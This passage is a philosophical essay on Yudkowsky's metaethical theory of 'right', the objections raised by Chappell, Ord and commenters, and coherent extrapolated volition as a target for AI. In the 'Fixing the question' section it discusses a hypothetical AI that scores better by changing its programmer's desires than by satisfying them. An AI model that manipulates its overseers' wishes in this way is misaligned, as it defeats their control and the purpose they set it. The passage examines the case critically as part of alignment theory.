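Chappell's objection applies even if all humans share a function. In 2011 he said that the appeal to computation allows only superficial disagreement, such as disagreement about the best means to a shared end. He thinks two people who knew every fact and every logical consequence could still disagree about which of their fundamental values were correct, and Yudkowsky's theory rules this out. Yudkowsky had already objected in 2008 that Chappell couldn't treat moral disagreement as an irrefutable premise before anyone had explained what it consists in. That is reasonable, but an intuition can be evidence without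 being irrefutable, and many people feel that two perfectly informed people could disagree about right and wrong.

### Can our deepest values be wrong?

Chappell also objected that on Yudkowsky's theory, people can know a priori that their own fundamental values are right. As with the metre stick, if Ann's idealised values fix what "right" refers to, and she knows this, she can know without any moral inquiry that those values are right. Chappell found such infallibility implausible.

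Yudkowsky says that people are fallible. In *The Meaning of Right* he denies any general principle of trusting our moral intuitions, and says we can examine any one of them in light of the others and reject it. But this fallibility concerns the values Ann has now. His account doesn't allow that she could reason perfectly, hear every argument, and still end up with the wrong values.

As with the metre, Ann probably hasn't learned much. She knows that her idealised values are right, whatever they are, but not whether they permit abortion. Her knowledge is also conditional, because Yudkowsky speaks of an ideal morality only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent. The comparison with the metre fails in another respect, because people worry that their upbringing or evolutionary history might have given them bad values that no amount of reflection would fix, while nobody worries that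 stick S might have been the wrong length for a metre. On Yudkowsky's theory, the worry about values makes no sense.

### Should preferences fix the reference?

Chappell's more general objection is that an adequately objective theory would keep preferences out of both the meaning of "right" and whatever fixes what the word refers to.

David Lewis had raised a similar doubt about his own theory in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. This seems to make values depend on us, since we might have been disposed to value other things. One can make the definition rigid by saying that values are what we are *actually* disposed to value. Then seasickness and petty sleaze would not have been values even if we had been disposed to value them.

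Lewis thought that this trick made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. People who valued seasickness and petty sleaze could have fixed the reference of the word "value" in the same way we do. They would have said "seasickness and petty sleaze are values", and what they said would have been true.

The same is true of Yudkowsky's theory. Because "right" is rigid, killing would still be wrong if Ann had taken the murder pill. But rigidity doesn't rule out the possibility that Ann's actual standards, after all possible reflection, approve of killing. If they do, then on this theory killing is right and has been all along, just as water would have been XYZ all along if chemists had found XYZ in our lakes.

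Yudkowsky could reply that Ann's horror at the idea is good evidence that killing isn't right by her standards. That is probably true of Ann, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. A commenter on *Inseparably Right*, Manon de Gaillande, noted that one could tell a paperclip maximizer that "good" means "maximizes paperclips" and reassure it with the rest of Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky wouldn't regard this as a defect, because he thinks no argument could move every possible mind. On his view, any theory that let us refute the paperclip maximizer in its own terms would have to be false.

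### The open question again

Moore used his open question to argue that goodness can't be identical to any natural property. Shackel (2021) says in *Constructing a Moorean 'Open Question' Argument* that how the argument is supposed to work is still controversial. Kripke and Putnam supplied what is now a standard reply, which is that two terms can pick out the same thing without the speaker knowing it. For example, water was H₂O in 1750, even though it was still an open question then whether it was.

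Moral Twin Earth is partly an attempt to revive Moore's argument after this reply. Wisdom describes it as combining Putnam's scenario with Moore's question. If "right" worked like "water", a speaker who learned what had fixed the word's reference would have no further question to ask, but Horgan and Timmons think one remains.

Yudkowsky's 2008 answer about 4 = 4 is close to the reply about water. He says that "that big function" and "right" are like two pointers in a computer program that lead to the same place. His 2012 remark that the question would still feel open is compatible with this, since it concerns how it feels to ask the question rather than what we are asking.

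Chappell's version of the question is harder to dismiss as a feeling. He says that we can coherently grant that our fully extrapolated values favor an act and still doubt that it is good. Other people share the doubt, including some who, unlike Chappell, aren't convinced that objective morality exists. Yudkowsky has to say that they are confused about what they are asking. He may be right, but then his theory revises how people think about morality more than his claim that it "adds up to moral normality" suggests.

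### Realism or relativism?

Yudkowsky called his theory "real and objective, just not universal" after Roko objected that it defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person. Roko then quoted a definition that counts moral claims as objective only if their truth doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or feelings. Yudkowsky said his theory met that definition and pointed again to the child on the train tracks. Roko answered that Yudkowsky had only written down his own feelings about the child and then claimed they were objective.

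They returned to the subject under Roko's later post, which defines "strong moral realism" as the view that almost all beings, given enough computing power and scientific knowledge, would agree on what state the universe ought to be in. Yudkowsky isn't a realist in this sense. Roko argued that his position works like anti-realism in practice, because it gives us no reason to expect aliens to discover our morality or to care about it if they did. Yudkowsky said he preferred to call himself a cognitivist, since "realism" was ambiguous, and denied being a relativist. He said a relativist would count humans' caring about babies among the reasons it is right to save them, and would have to say that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them.

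One commenter replied that this was still a kind of relativism. Relativists use "morality" for whatever logic compels a given agent on reflection, while Yudkowsky reserves the word for the logic that in fact compels humans. The commenter thought the difference was largely a matter of definition.

Dogramaci describes the relativism of the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street as the claim that moral judgements involve one more term than people used to think. On this view, a fact is a reason for someone to act only given some moral framework, and never simply a reason. Yudkowsky's one-place function has no such extra term, so he isn't a relativist in this sense. Dogramaci argues that if distant communities have different moral concepts, each may be saying something absolutely true with its own concept, and that this supports realism more than relativism. Similarly, people don't become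 relativists about chemistry when they learn that Oscar's double uses "water" for XYZ.

Chappell would say that this comparison is the problem, because Bob and Sally seem to disagree, while Oscar and his double don't. If Bob and Sally share a function, Yudkowsky can say there is a single truth about abortion for them to find. If they don't, each can state a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but it won't answer the other's question, and most people who call themselves moral realists were hoping for more than that.

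## How does a fixed "right" lead to coherent extrapolated volition, and does extrapolation give one answer?

Nobody can write down the function that Yudkowsky thinks "right" names, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build an AI that does what is right. Yudkowsky took up metaethics because of this problem. His proposed solution, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is for the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and to act where those wishes agree. He proposed CEV in 2004, before he wrote the 2008 posts about "right".

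### Fixing the question

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, an AI with instructions to do what its programmer wants finds it easier to change the programmer's desires than to satisfy them. Yudkowsky gives it these scores:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The AI gains by moving the programmer from the top row to the bottom one. Even if every satisfied desire scored the same regardless of its strength, an AI with a 90% chance of obtaining X and a 99.9% chance of obtaining Y would still do better by making the programmer want Y.

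Yudkowsky said that no patch could save this design, but a commenter suggested a fairly simple one: the AI could count only the desires that people had before it started running. It would then have to stay in the top row, where Y is worth nothing, and it would gain nothing by changing the programmer. This patch serves the same purpose as the word "actually" in Lewis's definition of value.

The patch stops the AI from rewriting desires, but it also commits the AI permanently to whatever the programmer wanted on one day, including any mistakes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told such a machine to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle.

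Yudkowsky therefore wants to fix the question and let the AI find the answer. He imagines a calculator that is clever enough to build an AI but can't access its own transistors, so it can't print out the question it is trying to answer. It can only have the AI read the question from the transistors. The AI must then answer that question. If it were instead scored on whether its answer matched the calculator's current question, it could change that question to an easy one.

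### What would people want?

In the simplest case of extrapolation, from Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV also extrapolates what people would want if they could think faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky illustrates the second condition with Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The third condition is there because people affect one another's values, and Yudkowsky doesn't want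 to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

Wishes cohere, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. The volitions must also be reasonably free of "muddle", his word for self-contradiction, and "spread", his word for unpredictability. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

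One commenter on *The Meaning of Right*, TGGP, thought that Arrow's impossibility theorem made the extrapolated volition of humanity meaningless. The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. Another commenter replied that the problem comes from using only rankings, which leave out how strongly people prefer one thing to another. Yudkowsky's definition includes strength of preference, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but someone still has to specify how to compare the strength of Fred's wishes with that of Steve's.

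Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting procedure. The AI would use it to ask what people want done, and they might want a different procedure or no AI at all. If human wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely". The AI would then call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

### Whose volition?

If "right" names each speaker's own function, Yudkowsky has no obvious reason to consult anyone else's. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* called Unknown argued that, on this theory, Yudkowsky was morally obliged to build his own morality into the AI, and everyone else was obliged to stop him because their moralities were bound to differ from his. Yudkowsky asked whether he seemed like someone who would do something that awful just because he was "morally obliged" to. He invited Unknown to find an account of moral obligation that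 doesn't oblige people to take over the world.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. On Arbital, the corresponding aim is to be "minimally jerky". A programmer is being a jerk if he reasons that every choice is equally selfish and so declares himself God-Emperor of Earth. The question is then what the least jerky alternative would be.

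So CEV doesn't follow from the theory of "right" alone. The theory implies that Yudkowsky should do what his own function favours, and CEV follows only with his further belief that this function favours giving everyone a say. A programmer who cared less about fairness could accept the whole theory and build an AI to serve only themselves. Yudkowsky would call this wrong, and on his theory his claim would be true, but the programmer need not have misunderstood anything. If all humans share nearly the same function, the choice of whom to extrapolate matters much less.

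### Ord's question about Mary

In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Toby Ord tried again to get a precise statement of the theory. He supposed that for each person P there is a question, Q_P, such that when P says "I should X", this means that X answers Q_P. He then asked where Q_P comes from.

Yudkowsky said this could mean several things. Evolution and the ideas P has picked up from other people produced Q_P. An AI would learn Q_P by examining P's brain. But P justifies a guess about what is good by appealing to Q_P itself, not its causes. He described Q_P as a starting state that also specifies how it changes in response to arguments, and he called the result of extrapolating it EV_Q_P.

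In a deliberately simple example from Ord, Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether Q_Mary was "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?"

Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary includes both the first question and Mary's responsiveness to the arguments. EV_Q_Mary can be the second question. He thought the ordinary word "should" already accounts for this responsiveness, so it refers to EV_Q_Mary.

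Suppose Mary can either go to a concert, which gives her 10 units of pleasure and gives nobody else any, or cook for two friends, which gives her 2 units and each friend 6. She currently prefers the concert, by 10 to 2. But the meal produces 14 units in total, so EV_Q_Mary favours the meal by 14 to 10. If Mary says "I should go to the concert", she is mistaken, even though the concert is what she currently wants.

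Ord's original summary, about what a fully informed person would attempt, leads to the same verdict about Mary. The two accounts lead to different verdicts when something other than an argument changes her, such as the murder pill.

Ord also asked whether two good changes could add up to a bad one. Mary on Monday might approve of her Tuesday standards, and on Tuesday approve of her Wednesday standards, even though on Monday she would have condemned the Wednesday ones. Yudkowsky replied, "That's progress," and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. His reply describes well how people came to reject slavery, but it could equally describe someone whom bad company corrupts in small steps that each seem acceptable at the time. To tell the two apart, we need a standard for which changes to approve.

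### The rules can't choose themselves

It would be circular to define the right rules for extrapolating Mary as whichever rules her extrapolated self would choose, because we need the rules before we can find out what that self would choose. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program with this definition either never halts or can output anything.

Extrapolation can output anything because almost any extrapolated person can approve of the process that produced them. One rule mentioned on Arbital is to adopt whichever procedure for determining rightness leads to the most paperclips. If this rule turned Mary into a paperclip maximizer, she would afterwards be glad someone had used it.

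Yudkowsky's answer is to start with rules that are good enough and let them improve. A programmer must choose the first rules by present moral judgement, and others can challenge that choice on moral grounds. Yudkowsky would always count responsiveness to factual arguments as valid, but admitted that even this was his own moral judgement, since a religious fundamentalist might value never changing at all.

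This gives the programmers more influence than their single vote would. Yudkowsky recognised in 2004 that different acceptable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each approved by its own standard, or might all lead to essentially the same one. He suggested that the AI could survey the possibilities and see whether one stood out as best, but the survey would also need a starting definition of "best".

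### Does the order of arguments matter?

Even with fixed rules, Mary might reach different conclusions depending on which argument she heard first. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in a reply to another reader. He said that people aren't very coherent to begin with, so hearing arguments in different orders might lead them to different stable sets of values.

He suggested that an AI should consider all the ways of extrapolating a person and see where they agree, rather than look for one ideal order for the arguments. Suppose there are three arguments, which Mary could hear in six orders. If she ends up opposing torture in all six, the AI can treat her opposition as part of her extrapolated volition. If she ends up favouring vegetarianism in only three, the AI should leave the matter open. In practice, the AI would have to sample the orders or find a shortcut, because twenty arguments have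 more than two quintillion orders.

Agreement also depends on which kinds of influence we include in the comparison. A commenter asked whether hitting someone with an iron rod counts as an argument. It doesn't, but other cases are harder, such as a speech that persuades mainly through its rhythm, or a true story chosen to make the listener angry. Including too many kinds of influence may leave Mary with no stable values, but if we include too few, we may get agreement only because we excluded whatever would have changed her mind.

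One reply is that Mary can also learn that the order in which she reads affects her values. Most people wouldn't want their values to depend on which book they happened to read first, so Mary might keep reflecting until hers didn't. This would probably remove some of the dependence, but her reaction to learning about the effect could also depend on what she had read.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know how much agreement to expect. Another commenter, Mike Blume, asked whether extrapolation would really lead a father whose culture practised female genital cutting to oppose it for his daughter. Yudkowsky replied that we should at least imagine the father knowing every life his daughter might lead as though he had lived it himself, which might or might not bring full empathy. He said he would want an AI to extrapolate across gaps at least as wide as the one between Archimedes and the modern world,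 but he left open whether Archimedes could cross that gap by thinking alone.

### Could "right" name nothing?

If different extrapolations of a person never agreed, "right" might not refer to anything. Yudkowsky speaks of an ideal morality only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent. But it seems that torturing a child would still be wrong even if someone proved that human values don't converge, so critics have concluded that "wrong" must mean something other than what Yudkowsky says it means.

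CEV can respond safely to incoherence, because the AI can act only where wishes agree and otherwise leave people's options open. Some of its defenders also think the plan doesn't need a unique answer, since there may be many futures people would be very glad to have, and an AI that brought about any of them would have done well.

This is a reasonable defence of the plan, but not of the claim that "right" names one fixed function. An AI can decline to act when extrapolations disagree, but a person who says that eating meat is wrong has made a claim, and the theory has to determine whether it is true. One option is to call an act definitely wrong if it is wrong under every reasonable extrapolation, definitely not wrong if it is wrong under none, and indeterminate otherwise. Similarly, "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, so "What is jade made of?" has no single answer, even though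 jade exists.

On this view, torture would probably still be definitely wrong, but many disputed moral questions might not have answers. That would be a considerable retreat from Yudkowsky's picture of Bob and Sally, who were supposed to be arguing about a question that had an answer, even though neither had worked it out yet.

### When should an AI take the reading?

Tom McCabe asked in the same comments what an AI should do if someone reprogrammed everyone to like murder. If the AI keeps updating to match what people value, it will help them kill. If it consulted humanity only once, before the reprogramming, it will try to stop them, possibly against the wishes of everyone alive. One commenter said that he would want everyone changed back and wouldn't take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe warned that someone from 1800 could have dismissed arguments against slavery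 in the same way.

Yudkowsky's distinction between arguments and drugs gives a partial answer. The AI should fix the starting point but allow changes that are acceptable under Q_P, which include those caused by abolitionist arguments but not those caused by reprogramming. This doesn't explain why the starting point should be today. If an earlier reprogramming had given us our present values, an AI built now would protect them equally.

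On Arbital, "right" stands for a logical constant that is fixed for each person at each time and equals the result of extrapolating that person. If Ann changes her mind tomorrow because of an argument that her extrapolation already covers, she can still mean the same thing by "right". But if a blow to the head changes her values, she may start to mean something else. Imagining her with a different brain doesn't change the constant, so the murder pill still doesn't make killing right.

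This comes very close to Ord's summary with the word "actually" added. Yudkowsky had written something similar in 2004, when he said that all he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more and were a better person, and "call it the right answer". He had objected to Ord partly because he wanted "should" to be about saving children and not about himself. On the later account, a claim about what is right is still about the output of a fixed function, but that function is linked by meaning to the speaker's mind.

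The comparison with arithmetic is weaker here. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* imagined that magic rewrote large parts of everyone's brain overnight. The old function would still exist, but nobody could consult it. If the magic had instead made everyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, people would soon notice the error because their bridges would fall down.

### Why listen to an idealised self?

TGGP objected that even if a computer proved he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing every argument, he would not defer to the version of himself that had heard them, because "He's not in charge, I am."

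When Fred asks for the wrong box, he should clearly listen to his better-informed self, who knows where the diamond is. Mary's case is different because the arguments change what she wants for its own sake. On Yudkowsky's theory, her extrapolated self is right about value only because the theory defines rightness by what that self would conclude, not because it has discovered a further fact about value that she missed.

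The Arbital article compares extrapolation to counting sand. An AI could find out how many grains are on a beach by working out what number you would believe if you knew everything it knew and could think very quickly, even though your brain doesn't determine the number. But we trust this procedure because we have an independent idea of what counting sand correctly means, and we could check the answer by counting. We can't check Mary's extrapolated values this way, since any standard we used would have to come from our own values.

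A defender can reply that people already give some authority to versions of themselves that are better placed to judge. Most of us would rather make a hard decision after a night's sleep than before one, and would want to know if a belief we relied on was false. Extrapolation could start with the changes that nearly everybody endorses and proceed cautiously from there. These preferences give us good reason to trust the first few steps, but that reason weakens as the extrapolated self becomes harder to recognise.

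Yudkowsky shared this worry in 2004. He imagined that our very distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. He thought this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with it. Later in the same document, he demoted his rules about how much influence such wishes should have, because the rules might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

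This caution makes sense for a machine that might extrapolate badly. But if "right" simply names the result of the extrapolation, then a correct extrapolation that favoured cheesecake would make it right to fill our lives with cheesecake, however strange that seemed to us. Yudkowsky didn't think people should treat one another this way. He wrote that if a friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".
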